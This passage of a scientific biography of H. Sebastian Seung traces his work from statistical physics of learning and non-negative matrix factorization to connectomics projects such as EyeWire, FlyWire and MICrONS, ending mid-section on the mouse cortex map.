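# H. Sebastian Seung: a scientific biography

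## Physics, Bell Labs and theories of neural networks, 1982 to 2005

H. Sebastian Seung is an American physicist turned neuroscientist who helped create connectomics, the field in which researchers make and interpret maps of brain wiring. He is a professor of neuroscience and computer science at Princeton University, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in April 2026 (Fuller-Wright, *Sebastian Seung elected to the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). Until 2006 he did no mapping and worked as a theorist, writing equations for how networks of neurons might learn and remember.

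A neuron, or nerve cell, sends brief electrical pulses along a thin fibre, and the number of pulses per second is its firing rate. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals another, either raising the second neuron's activity (an excitatory synapse) or lowering it (an inhibitory one). A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. An artificial neural network is a loose mathematical imitation of a nervous system. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. Training the network means changing the weights until the outputs are correct.

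### From superconductors to neurons

Seung entered Harvard in 1982, at sixteen, and was taking graduate physics courses by his second year, according to the New York Times Magazine's *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* (2015). He stayed for his doctorate and finished it in 1990 under the theorist David Nelson, with a thesis called "Physics of Lines and Surfaces".

The lines were vortex lines. A magnetic field enters certain superconductors only as these thin threads, and in high-temperature superconductors heat makes them wander. Seung analyzed them with statistical mechanics, which uses the probabilities of different arrangements to work out how large numbers of interacting parts behave. The surfaces were flexible membranes. A defect in the regular lattice of a flat sheet strains the material around it, and a flexible sheet can relieve the strain by buckling out of the plane.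 Seung simulated this buckling as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state like freezing, and compared it with standard models of magnetism, including the Ising model, in which every tiny magnet points either up or down.

In the summer of 1989, before finishing his thesis, Seung interned at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. There he met the Israeli physicist Haim Sompolinsky, who gave him the problem of how a network of neurons could produce an "Aha!" moment, in which learning leads to sudden understanding. According to The New York Times Magazine, this meeting began his turn to neuroscience. He then took a postdoctoral appointment under Sompolinsky at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and returned to Bell Labs as a member of its Theoretical Physics Department before moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

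The best date for Seung's move from Bell Labs to MIT is 1998. The Org's *Sebastian Seung*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, puts him at Bell Labs from 1992 to 1998 and at MIT from 1998. The entry is weak evidence alone, but Academic Tree's *H Sebastian Seung*, a record of who trained whom in science, also lists Edward Boyden as his research assistant at MIT in 1998–1999. Some accounts date the move to 2004, but that cannot be right, because MIT News called him an MIT assistant professor in 1999 and again in *Three named as new HHMI investigators* (2000).

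### Sudden learning in a simple network

In 1992, Seung, Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby published "Statistical mechanics of learning from examples", a long treatment of the "Aha!" problem. They imagined two networks of the same design. A "teacher" with fixed, hidden weights labels a set of random examples, and a "student" adjusts its own weights to reproduce the labels. They focused on the student's generalization error, the fraction of new examples that it labels differently from the teacher.

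The jump appears in about the simplest network there is, a perceptron: one unit that forms a weighted sum of N inputs and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is not. Suppose also that every weight is either +1 or −1, like the magnets of the Ising model. Let R measure how far student and teacher agree, with R = 1 if all their weights match and R = 0 if only half do, as they would by chance. For large N, geometry fixes the generalization error:

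ε(R) = arccos(R) / π

This equals 0.5 at R = 0, which is guessing, and 0 at R = 1.

The examples favour students with low error, but mediocre students are far more numerous than good ones. Exactly one student matches the teacher in every weight, while an astronomical number match it in about half. The logarithm of the number of students at a given R, divided by N, is an entropy:

s(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = (1 + R)/2 is the fraction of weights that match

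If training is noisy, with the noise playing the part of temperature in physics, then the most probable student is the one that minimizes

f(R) = x ε(R) − s(R)

where x is the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. (This simple form holds when the noise is strong and the examples are correspondingly many. The general case takes much heavier mathematics.)

While x is small, the entropy dominates and the typical student performs poorly. It improves gradually as examples accumulate. Then, at x ≈ 1.70, f for the typical student reaches zero, its value for the perfect student, and the most probable R jumps from about 0.58 to 1. Generalization error falls from roughly 30 per cent to zero.

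A barrier separates the mediocre state from the perfect one, just as a barrier separates supercooled water from ice. Flipping a small fraction δ of the perfect student's weights raises its error in proportion to √δ, but the entropy rises only about as fast as δ ln(1/δ), which is far smaller when δ is small. A student that is almost right has lost a good deal of accuracy, and there are too few students like it to make up for that loss. The barrier remains until x ≈ 2.08, so a student that changes a few weights at a time can stay in the mediocre state long after the perfect one has become more probable.

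The "Aha!" result applies only to some networks and rules. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found that networks with continuously adjustable weights and smooth outputs improve gradually, with error falling as an inverse power of the number of examples. The leap to perfection also requires a rule that the student can represent exactly. The calculation gives the most probable student after unlimited training, but not how long a practical procedure would take to find it. Still, it answered Sompolinsky's question in principle by showing that sudden understanding can arise from counting in a large enough system, without special machinery.

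### How the brain holds the eyes still

At Bell Labs Seung also studied one of the simplest forms of short-term memory in animals. When the eyes jump to a new target, the brain sends the eye muscles a brief burst, then a steady signal that keeps the eyes from drifting back. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, recounts how recordings from the nerve cells that drive these muscles revealed the two signals, the first proportional to the eye's velocity and the second to its position. Adding up velocity over time, which mathematicians call integration, gives position, so theorists proposed that some network in the brain must integrate the velocity signal. About two decades later physiologists located that network in the brainstem.

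The difficulty is that a single neuron forgets quickly. Seung's 1996 paper on the problem, "How the brain keeps the eyes still", relied on feedback. Let r be a cell's firing rate, and let it decay with a time constant T when left alone, so that after a time T about 37 per cent remains. Now let the network return to the cell a fraction w of its own output:

T dr/dt = −r + w r + input

With no input, the right-hand side is −(1 − w) r, so the activity decays with a time constant of T/(1 − w) instead of T. If T is 0.1 seconds, feedback of w = 0.9 stretches the memory to 1 second, and w = 0.99 stretches it to 10 seconds. At w = 1 the cell holds its rate indefinitely, and at w = 1.01 the activity grows even without input. A cell with a time constant of 0.1 seconds therefore needs feedback accurate to about one per cent to hold a memory for ten seconds.

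In a full network, many cells supply each other's feedback, and the condition applies to patterns of activity across all of them. Seung proposed that the synapses balance decay almost perfectly for one pattern, while every other pattern dies away fast. The network then settles at a point on a line of possible states. The strength of the surviving pattern determines the position on the line, and each position corresponds to one direction of gaze. A burst moves the state along the line, and the state stays where the burst leaves it. This arrangement is called a line attractor.

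The obvious worry is that the feedback must be finely tuned, since too much causes runaway firing and too little causes a leak. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback*, a later paper on the same system, describes this problem and pursues the hypothesis that the brain tunes itself with an error signal from vision. This is plausible because the whole scene slides across the retina when the eyes drift. Slower components would also help. If T were 1 second, w = 0.9 would be enough for a ten-second memory, and *The performance of mind* cites evidence that one type of synapse in this network lengthens the synaptic currents a hundredfold.

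A second concern has been harder to resolve. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, agreed that the line attractor explains a large set of observations. But they showed that a great many different networks, with different balances between excitation and inhibition, can act as line attractors. A good fit to recorded firing therefore does not show which cells connect to which.

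### Non-negative matrix factorization

Seung's most widely used result from these years came from work with Daniel Lee, a colleague at Bell Labs who would also join Samsung in 2018. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables:

V ≈ WH

If V holds pictures, each column lists the pixel values of one picture. Each column of W is then a "basis image", and each column of H gives how much of each basis image to add to rebuild one picture. Because neither W nor H contains negative numbers, basis images can be added but never subtracted.

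In 1999 Lee and Seung published the test that made the method famous. They took 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels, and asked for 49 basis images. This replaced the 876,869 numbers in V with 136,710 in W and H together. They compared NMF with two older methods. Vector quantization, which must represent each face by a single basis image, produced 49 prototype faces. Principal component analysis, which permits negative numbers, produced ghostly whole faces that cancel one another in complicated ways. The NMF basis images were mostly blank, with a mouth, a nose or another feature in one place. Because NMF cannot subtract, an unwanted patch in a basis image stays in every face that uses it, which favours small pieces that combine freely.

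Lee and Seung ran the same procedure on 30,991 encyclopedia articles, with word counts in place of pixels and 200 features, and it grouped words by topic. "Lead" appeared with copper and steel in one group and with law and rules in another. In the brain, firing rates cannot be negative, and a synapse does not switch between exciting and inhibiting. They suggested that these constraints might help the brain represent objects by their parts, but the face experiment tested only the mathematics. They also warned that the method might fail on objects seen from very different angles.

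Lee and Seung's *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000) gave two procedures for finding W and H, each using a different measure of the misfit between V and WH. The first measure is the squared error, the sum of (V − WH)² over all entries. The second is a divergence, the sum of V ln(V/WH) − V + WH, which is related to a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Both procedures start from positive numbers and alternate between updating H and updating W.

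| Misfit | New H | New W |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH) | W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ) |
| Divergence | H × (Wᵀ(V/WH)) / (column sums of W) | W × ((V/WH)Hᵀ) / (row sums of H) |

Adjacent letters denote matrix products, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and × and / work entry by entry. In the divergence rules, the update for row a of H divides by the sum of column a of W, and the update for column a of W divides by the sum of row a of H. Every update multiplies a non-negative number by a non-negative factor, so the entries of W and H can't turn negative. If V equals WH, the factors are all 1 and W and H don't change.

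In a small example of the squared-error rule, V is the single column (2, 4), W is (1, 1), and h starts at 1. The approximation Wh is (1, 1), and the squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. The numerator WᵀV is 2 + 4 = 6 and the denominator WᵀWh is 2, so h becomes 1 × 6/2 = 3. The approximation is now (3, 3) and the error is 1 + 1 = 2, the lowest possible with this W. Updating W next gives (6/9, 12/9), or (2/3, 4/3), and multiplying this by h = 3 gives exactly (2, 4).

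The rule is ordinary gradient descent, which moves downhill on the error, with an unusual step size. Each entry of H gets its own step, equal to its present value divided by the matching entry of WᵀWH, which cancels the subtraction in the usual formula. In the example, the step is 1/2 and the downhill slope is 6 − 2 = 4, which again takes h from 1 to 3. Steps this large could easily overshoot, and most of the 2000 paper is a proof that they do not. Lee and Seung built a function G that is simpler than the error F(h), lies on or above it everywhere, and touches it at the current value of h. The multiplicative update moves h exactly to the lowest point of G. This move cannot raise G, and since F starts equal to G and never lies above it, the move cannot raise F either.

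The procedure may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, because the error has a single valley when only W or only H varies, but not when both do. In *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), a guide to the proofs, Cho points out that an entry equal to zero stays at zero, because the procedure updates entries by multiplication. This is why users start from positive numbers. It also means that Lee and Seung slightly overstated their result when they wrote that repetition is guaranteed to reach a local optimum. Their argument shows only that the error never rises.

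The factorization itself was not new either. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, had described a non-negative form of factor analysis that weights each entry of the data table by how uncertain its measurement is, and Lee and Seung cited later work by the pair. Astronomers and medical imagers had used similar updates with one of the two factor tables held fixed. Lee and Seung added two one-line update rules, a proof that the rules never make the fit worse, and the striking claim about parts.

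That claim drew the most searching response. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, asked when the factorization has only one answer, and whether that answer is the true one. If every number in V is strictly positive, many different answers fit equally well, because one can blend a little of every basis image into the others and still rebuild the data. They then proved that NMF must recover the true parts, apart from their order and scale, under three conditions:

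- Every picture is a sum of non-negative parts, each of which appears in one of several positions.
- Each part in each position has a pixel of its own, which lights up for nothing else.
- The collection contains every combination of parts and positions.

To test the theorem, they drew 256 pictures of a stick-figure swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions (4⁴ = 256), and ran Lee and Seung's code on them. The code recovered all 16 limb positions. The torso, which violated the theorem's conditions because it never moved, left faint traces in several of them.

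Photographs of faces do not meet these conditions, because no collection of real people includes every combination of nose and mouth. Lee and Seung had rescaled their images so that the darkest pixels were exactly zero, which did avoid the strictly positive case. The face result is best read as an observation that NMF tends to give local, recognizable pieces, without assurance that they are the "right" ones, and this has been enough for most later uses.

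In May 2000 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, made Seung one of 48 new investigators, giving his laboratory generous long-term support. According to The New York Times Magazine, he won tenure at MIT a year earlier than usual, became a full professor at once, and was lecturing around the world on his mathematical theories of neural wiring. In 2005 he was also losing faith in those theories because nobody could check the wiring.

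## The turn to connectomics at MIT, 2005 to 2014

In 2005 neuroscientists could propose theories of neural circuits much faster than they could rule any out. Recordings of neurons firing could not establish how a circuit was wired, and nobody had a practical way to trace the connections among thousands of neurons. Seung told the New York Times Magazine that decades might pass without anyone learning whether any of the theories were correct.

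### Tank's advice and Denk's microscope

That November, Seung had lunch with David Tank, a mentor from Bell Labs, during the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington. Tank told him about Winfried Denk, a former colleague now in Heidelberg, who had built a machine that imaged brain tissue in enough detail to show the connections between individual neurons. People still had to follow each neuron by eye through thousands of blurry pictures. Tank advised Seung to write a program to do the tracing, which meant giving up the work he was known for.

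Seung proposed the idea to two of his graduate students. They and the rest of the laboratory thought it was terrible. After several weeks of argument, he decided that the project would be more interesting than his theories and, in the end, less risky. He and the two students spent much of January 2006 with Denk, learning how to analyze the images.

The only complete connectome at the time was that of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. A team under the biologist Sydney Brenner began slicing and photographing worms in 1970 and published the result in 1986. Tracing the neurons through the photographs with pens took more than a dozen years. Seung estimated that one person would need about a million years to trace a cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A human brain fills roughly a million cubic millimetres, so tracing all of it would take about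 a trillion years.

Some MIT colleagues said privately that Seung had gone off the rails, and he recalled that the more snobbish theorists found the project "too blue-collar". His students' successes met with indifference for years.

He also lost his main source of funding, though accounts differ on when. The New York Times Magazine reports that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) withdrew its support in 2010, but HHMI's *2011 Annual Report* (2011) still lists him among its MIT investigators, and a biography on EyeWire's website gives him the same title after February 2012. HHMI probably decided in 2010 to end his funding and kept paying it until 2012. Under its *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, a scientist who fails a review normally keeps the appointment, salary and laboratory budget for two more years. HHMI issued that policy only in 2014, but it may have followed the same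 practice earlier.

### From images to neurons

The thinnest nerve fibres are less than 100 nanometres across, too fine for an ordinary light microscope to separate in packed tissue, but an electron microscope can resolve them. In Denk's version, the microscope images the top of a small block of stained tissue, a blade shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope images the fresh surface. Repeating this thousands of times produces a three-dimensional image. Turaga, whose doctoral thesis Seung supervised, estimated the images of a single column of cortex at hundreds of terabytes in that thesis, *Learning image segmentation and hierarchies by learning ultrametric distances* (2009).

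The program then has to segment the image, which means assigning each point to the neuron it belongs to. Seung's group used a convolutional network, an artificial neural network that applies the same learned filters at every position of an image. Yann LeCun and others at Bell Labs had developed such networks in the 1980s to read handwritten digits.

Jain, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Learning of Image Restoration with Convolutional Networks*, trained a convolutional network on electron microscope images that experts had cleaned up by hand. Denk and two members of his group were co-authors. Three established methods of image restoration did about as well as simple thresholding, which sorts points by brightness alone. The convolutional network, with more than 34,000 adjustable weights, did better, and only its output was clean enough to segment. The paper appeared five years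 before convolutional networks became dominant in computer vision. Lee, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Nets for Reconstructing Neural Circuits From Brain Images*, write that the networks were first applied to the boundaries of neurons at about this time.

Srinivas Turaga, Seung and their co-authors then changed what the network had to learn. In a paper published in 2010, "Convolutional networks can learn to generate affinity graphs for image segmentation", they trained it to score the link between each pair of neighbouring points. The score, or affinity, is high if the two points seem to belong to the same neuron. The whole procedure runs as follows:

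1. Slice and image the tissue.
2. Trace the neurons by hand in a small part of the image, to provide correct answers.
3. Train the network on those answers, then let it score every link in the rest of the image.
4. Delete all links that score below a threshold. Points that a chain of surviving links still joins form one segment.
5. Correct the remaining errors by hand, a step called proofreading.

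The fourth step is simple, but small mistakes can have large effects. For example, two thin neurons might lie side by side, each four points long. Six links join neighbouring points within the neurons, and four links join one neuron to the other. If the network gives 0.9 to each of the six and 0.1 to each of the four, a threshold of 0.5 produces two correct segments.

Now suppose the network gives one of the crossing links 0.6. That link survives, and all eight points become a single segment. The network is wrong about only one link in ten, but 16 of the 28 pairs of points are wrong, because every point in one neuron shares a segment with every point in the other. If instead the network gives 0.4 to the middle link of one neuron, that neuron splits in half and 4 pairs are wrong.

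Other mistakes do not affect the map. If four points in a neuron form a square with a link along each side, losing one link leaves them connected through the other three. A network can therefore produce a perfect map despite many mistakes, or a badly wrong one even when it gets most links right.

Turaga, Briggman and colleagues, in *Maximin affinity learning of image segmentation* (2009), dealt with this by training the network to reduce the number of wrong pairs instead of the number of wrong links. A chain of links is only as strong as its weakest link. For any two points i and j, they defined

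A\*(i, j) = the largest value, over all chains from i to j, of the lowest affinity in the chain

The two points end up in the same segment exactly when A\* is above the threshold. At each training step the program picks two points, which may be far apart, and finds the one link that sets their A\*. It then adjusts the network to raise that link's affinity if the points belong together and lower it if they don't. In the merger above, the faulty link sets A\* for all 16 wrongly joined pairs, so picking pairs at random corrects it in 16 steps out of 28. Ordinary training, which picks neighbouring points at random, would reach it in one step out of ten.

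The new method is slower than ordinary training because the program must score a whole region before it can find the decisive link. Turaga and colleagues therefore kept the regions small, at 21 points on a side, and gave the network 500,000 steps of ordinary training first. On images of rabbit retina, the new method classified pairs of points almost perfectly and clearly beat ordinary training. But the test image was a cube only 100 points on a side, far too small to hold a whole neuron. A neuron can run through thousands of such cubes, and a wrong link in any one of them could ruin its reconstruction, so the method still needed human help.

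### EyeWire

Seung's laboratory found many of those people through EyeWire, an online game that it opened to testers in February 2012 and launched that December. Mark Richardson created the game, and Amy Robinson built up and studied its community. Denk's group had already made the game's images by scanning a mouse retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

*Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) describes how the game worked. A player received a cubic image, 256 points on a side, in which part of one neuron was already coloured, and had to colour the rest of that neuron. The software had divided the cube into pieces smaller than a neuron, and each click coloured a whole piece, which was much faster than painting point by point.

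Typically five to ten people play the same cube. The game has no answer key, so the highest scores go to players who choose the same pieces as the others. The players' votes then decide which pieces are coloured, and votes from players who have been less accurate count for less. On a test neuron, the vote was much more accurate than any of 5,881 individual players. Where the coloured neuron leaves the cube, the software creates a new cube for others to continue.

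Some errors remained after the vote. A false branch usually looked wrong in a view of the whole cell once it had grown long enough. Players reported such branches, and laboratory experts, playing as GrimReaper, cut them off. The experts also extended branches that players had ended too soon.

By early 2014 more than 100,000 people from over 130 countries had registered for EyeWire, but the top 100 players had completed about half of all finished cubes. Players' accuracy kept improving over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours of practice. EyeWire therefore succeeded more by finding and training a few very dedicated players than by averaging a crowd's guesses. It did not replace paid laboratory workers, who reconstructed 59 of the 79 large cells at the centre of the 2014 study. Players reconstructed 29, with nine cells done by both groups. Kim and colleagues rejected the idea that the "wisdom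 of the crowd" should replace experts.

### How a retina might detect motion

The study addressed how the retina detects the direction of motion, a question that had been open for half a century. The cells that sense light do not respond to direction, but some of the retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, fire strongly when an object moves one way and weakly when it moves the other. The direction must therefore be computed by the wiring between the light-sensing cells and the ganglion cells.

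Earlier experiments pointed to the starburst amacrine cell, a flat cell whose branches spread out from its body. Each branch responds more strongly to motion outward from the cell body than to motion inward. This preference persists after drugs block inhibitory synapses, which leaves only the excitatory input from bipolar cells. Bipolar cells carry signals from the light sensors and have no preferred direction themselves. Denk's group had already used the same images to show that starburst branches connect selectively to ganglion cells according to preferred direction. Seung's group asked how the branches acquire their preferred direction.

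Kim and colleagues reconstructed 195 bipolar cells along with the 79 starburst cells, all from the "Off" pathway, which responds when light dims. They sorted the bipolar cells into five types and measured how much of the starburst surface each type touched. Two types, BC2 and BC3a, made most of the contact. BC2 mainly touched starburst branches near the cell body, and BC3a farther out. Other laboratories had found that BC2 responds to light 50 to 100 milliseconds later than BC3a.

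To see why this could matter, suppose that the BC2 contacts are 60 micrometres closer to the cell body than the BC3a contacts, and that BC2 takes 75 milliseconds longer to respond. An edge moving outward at 0.8 millimetres per second reaches the BC2 contacts 75 milliseconds before the BC3a contacts. This offsets BC2's delay, so both signals reach the branch together and add up. An edge moving inward at the same speed reaches the BC2 contacts 75 milliseconds after the BC3a contacts. BC2's delay adds another 75 milliseconds, so the two signals arrive 150 milliseconds apart and don't reinforce each other.

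Seung worked this into a mathematical model with help from Bardia Behabadi and Michael Campos. If I(x, t) is the brightness pattern at position x along the branch and time t, the branch's output is

O(t) = [ ∫∫ W(x, t − t′) I(x, t′) dx dt′ ]⁺, where W(x, t) = Uₛ(x) vₛ(t) + Uₜ(x) vₜ(t)

Here Uₛ and Uₜ describe where BC2 and BC3a contact the branch, and vₛ and vₜ describe how each responds over time. The superscript + replaces negative values with zero. Without this step, the weighted sum would give the same average output for both directions, even though the peaks differ.

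The model also uses the fact that BC2's response is sustained, while BC3a's is brief and followed by a dip below the cell's resting level. If the dip comes 150 milliseconds after the peak, it coincides with the signal from BC2 when the edge moves inward, and cancels it. The circuit would thus combine two classic proposals for detecting motion, one in which signals reinforce each other in the preferred direction and one in which they cancel in the opposite direction.

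An older theory had placed the delay inside the starburst branch, where signals from near the cell body have farther to travel to the tip. This explains why the tips prefer outward motion, but it also predicts that voltage at the cell body should favour inward motion, and recordings show that it favours outward motion. The new model avoids this problem. It also predicts that light on the far end of a branch should produce a faster response at the cell body than light near the cell body, which is surprising but can be tested experimentally.

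Neuroscientists often estimate wiring by assuming that cells whose branches overlap are connected. Here, only tracing could reveal the pattern, because BC3a, BC3b and BC4 all overlap with starburst branches at the same depth in the retina, but BC3a touches them far more than the other two do.

The evidence for the mechanism was still indirect. The stain did not mark the structures that identify synapses, so Kim and colleagues had to use contact area as a substitute, and the timing data came from other retinas. Later work has mostly supported the idea. Seung's group reported a matching arrangement in the "On" pathway in 2016, and Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, found support for it in measurements of the input that starburst branches receive. But this mechanism cannot be the only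 one, because ganglion cells remained direction-selective when Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, removed the directional preference of starburst branches. The team traced the remaining selectivity to differences in timing between the excitation and inhibition that ganglion cells receive.

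### "I am my connectome"

While this work was still obscure, Seung became its best-known advocate. In a 2010 TED talk, "I am my connectome", and in the 2012 book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are*, he argued that a person's memories, skills and personality lie mainly in the pattern of connections between neurons. In the book he wrote, "You are more than your genes. You are your connectome." Genes are fixed at conception, but experience keeps changing the connectome by strengthening, weakening, creating and eliminating synapses, and by growing and pruning the branches of neurons.

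Seung presented this as a hypothesis for connectomics to test, although the slogan makes it sound settled. One test he proposed involves HVC, a brain region that controls the timing of a songbird's song. Its neurons may fire in a fixed sequence because each group excites the next. If so, a researcher should be able to predict the sequence from the wiring diagram alone.

Seung's favourite image for the self was a river. The water stands for the brain's electrical activity, which changes from moment to moment, and the riverbed stands for the connectome. The bed guides the water, which reshapes the bed over time. Seung told the New York Times Magazine that people tend to identify with the water and resist the idea that the self could be something as static as a wiring diagram.

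He supported the claim with cases such as Anna Bågenholm's. She was a doctor who fell through ice while skiing in Norway in 1999. She was under the ice for more than an hour, her heart stopped and her temperature fell to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about 14 °C), yet she recovered and went back to work. Her memories must have survived in some form that did not depend on continuous neural activity. The case fits Seung's view, but it doesn't show that the wiring held her memories, since the chemical state of her neurons might also have survived the cold.

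Seung also proposed that some mental disorders are "connectopathies", or disorders of wiring, and named autism and schizophrenia as candidates. Researchers had long looked for signs of such disorders in the sizes of brain regions. Seung called this "neo-phrenology", because the correlations appear only in large groups and reveal little about any individual. He hoped comparing connectomes would be more informative. In 2012 this was a research proposal, as nobody had mapped even a small mammal's brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch objected in a review of the book that some brain diseases arise from faults inside neurons or in their supporting cells.

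The last chapters of *Connectome* turn to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology will revive them, and to mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a mind to a computer by emulating the brain. Seung treated cryonics as another claim that researchers could test with connectomics, by examining a frozen brain under an electron microscope. If death and freezing had destroyed the connections, on his hypothesis no future technology could recover the person's memories. If the connections were intact, the idea would be harder to ridicule. He also considered preserving brains chemically in plastic, which would need no liquid nitrogen or other upkeep.

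He discussed two standards for successful uploading. The simulation might behave so much like the original person that friends and family could not tell the difference, or it might itself feel that it was the same person. He wrote that if progress stayed exponential, finding whole human connectomes "will become easy well before the end of the twenty-first century", but he did not claim that either standard was close to being met. He also sympathized with the motive behind uploading, writing that "transhumanism lends meaning to lives that were robbed of it by science". Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology.

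The sharpest objection came from Eve Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University who studies the circuits of only about 30 neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Marder showed that neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through whole regions of a nervous system, can fundamentally change what such a circuit does without changing its wiring. A wiring diagram does not show these chemicals. Research on the worm also suggested that a wiring diagram is not enough. Almost three decades after Brenner's team published the worm's connectome, biologists knew which neurons drive it forward or backward but could not say how it remembers, partly because they had little data on the activity of its neurons and very few other worm connectomes to compare with the first.

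Marder said the connectome is "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient" for understanding the brain. Seung agreed, and replied, "Necessary is still a pretty strong word, right?" His reply defends making the maps better than it defends the claim "You are your connectome", since a theory of a circuit is hard to test without its wiring, as the retina study had just shown. But if the same wiring can behave differently depending on its chemistry, a copy of the wiring alone may not be enough to reproduce a person, and anyone who hopes to upload a mind would have to measure much more.

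## Princeton and the maps of fly and mouse brains, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Seung left MIT for Princeton University, where he joined the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and the computer science department. David Tank, whose advice over lunch had started him on connectomics, was already there. One of Seung's aims at Princeton was to find a memory in the wiring of a mouse's brain. If experience changes the connectome, as he had argued in his book, a researcher could record a mouse's neurons while it uses a memory, then map the connections between those neurons and look for the ones that account for the recorded activity.

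That search continues. Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, which describes the laboratory's current work, lists mouse memory circuits as a joint project with Tank. It also highlights a 2025 preprint on CA3, a part of the hippocampus where theorists have long expected memories to be stored in the connections between neighbouring cells. The preprint describes how inputs and inhibition reach those cells, which is groundwork for finding a memory. Seung's group also spent much of the decade on two far larger maps, of a whole fly brain and a piece of mouse cortex.

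### The fly connectome

The images for the fly map came from Davi Bock's laboratory, then at HHMI's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Bock's group took the brain of one adult female fruit fly, an organ smaller than a poppy seed, cut it into slices about 40 nanometres thick, and passed a beam of electrons through each slice. Loose slices can give sharper pictures than the solid blocks in Denk's microscope, but they stretch and fold, so software has to realign them. The group released its 21 million images to the public.

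Mala Murthy, a Princeton neuroscientist who studies flies, began working with Seung in 2018. Their laboratories realigned Bock's images and segmented them automatically. Segmentation had improved greatly since EyeWire, so people could start from large pieces of neuron and correct the mistakes. In Princeton Engineering's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain*, Seung estimated that the map would have taken almost 50,000 person-years without AI, whereas proofreading with AI took about 33 person-years.

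Sven Dorkenwald, then a graduate student in Seung's laboratory, led FlyWire, the proofreading consortium, with Murthy and Seung. For the mouse project, he and his colleagues had already built software that let many people correct one segmentation together online, and they adapted it for the fly. Murthy and Seung opened the unfinished map to fly researchers from the first day and asked them in return to "help us proofread and annotate it as you go".

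At first, laboratories corrected only the neurons they wanted to study. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The project also hired proofreading companies. Gregory Jefferis, of the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology and the University of Cambridge, and Bock, who had moved to the University of Vermont, led the classification of every neuron. According to the credits on the project's website, FlyWire, Murthy's and Seung's groups classified the neurons within the optic lobes, the parts of the brain behind the eyes that process vision. Other groups at Janelia wrote the software that found the synapses.

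The results appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. The main paper, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues' *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), reported 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as in the worm, and 54.5 million synapses between them. According to Princeton, the consortium had members from more than 146 laboratories at 122 institutions.

The wiring diagram omits more than half of the roughly 130 million synapses that the software detected. A synapse appears in the diagram only if both of its ends belong to proofread neurons. The team attached 93.7 per cent of the sending ends to such neurons, but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving ends, because most receiving ends sit on fine twigs that proofreaders often left unattached. Multiplying the two rates gives 42 per cent, or about 54.5 million synapses in the diagram.

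The missing synapses matter less than one might expect, because connected neurons in a fly usually share several. In most of their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if the map had at least five synapses from one to the other, a threshold that also removes many false detections. If synapses went missing at random, a pair of neurons with 20 real synapses would keep about eight and meet this threshold 97 times in 100. A pair with only five would meet it about once in 75. (Real losses are more clustered, since one missing twig can take several synapses with it.) The map is therefore reliable for strong connections but not for weak ones.

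The reconstructions of neurons are more reliable. When proofreaders went over 826 of them again, the earlier versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume, on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrongly added pieces. Strong connections also largely agreed with an earlier map of about half of another fly's central brain, so a map of one fly should be useful for studying others. The newer map leaves out electrical synapses, which are direct channels between cells, because the images are too coarse to identify them.

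Some of the first findings required a map of the whole brain. Only 524 neurons run from the central brain back to the optic lobes, yet half of all optic-lobe neurons receive at least five synapses from them. Even the early stages of a fly's vision may therefore depend on activity elsewhere in its brain.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The mouse project, MICrONS, began in 2016, before the fly project, and finished after it. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had given "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. MICrONS was an attempt to produce it. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, paid for much of the work, hoping that the brain's methods would improve machine learning. More than 150 researchers from 22 institutions took part, jointly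 led by teams at Baylor College of Medicine, the Allen Institute for Brain Science and Princeton, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*.

The work had to follow a set order because mapping destroys the tissue. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages.

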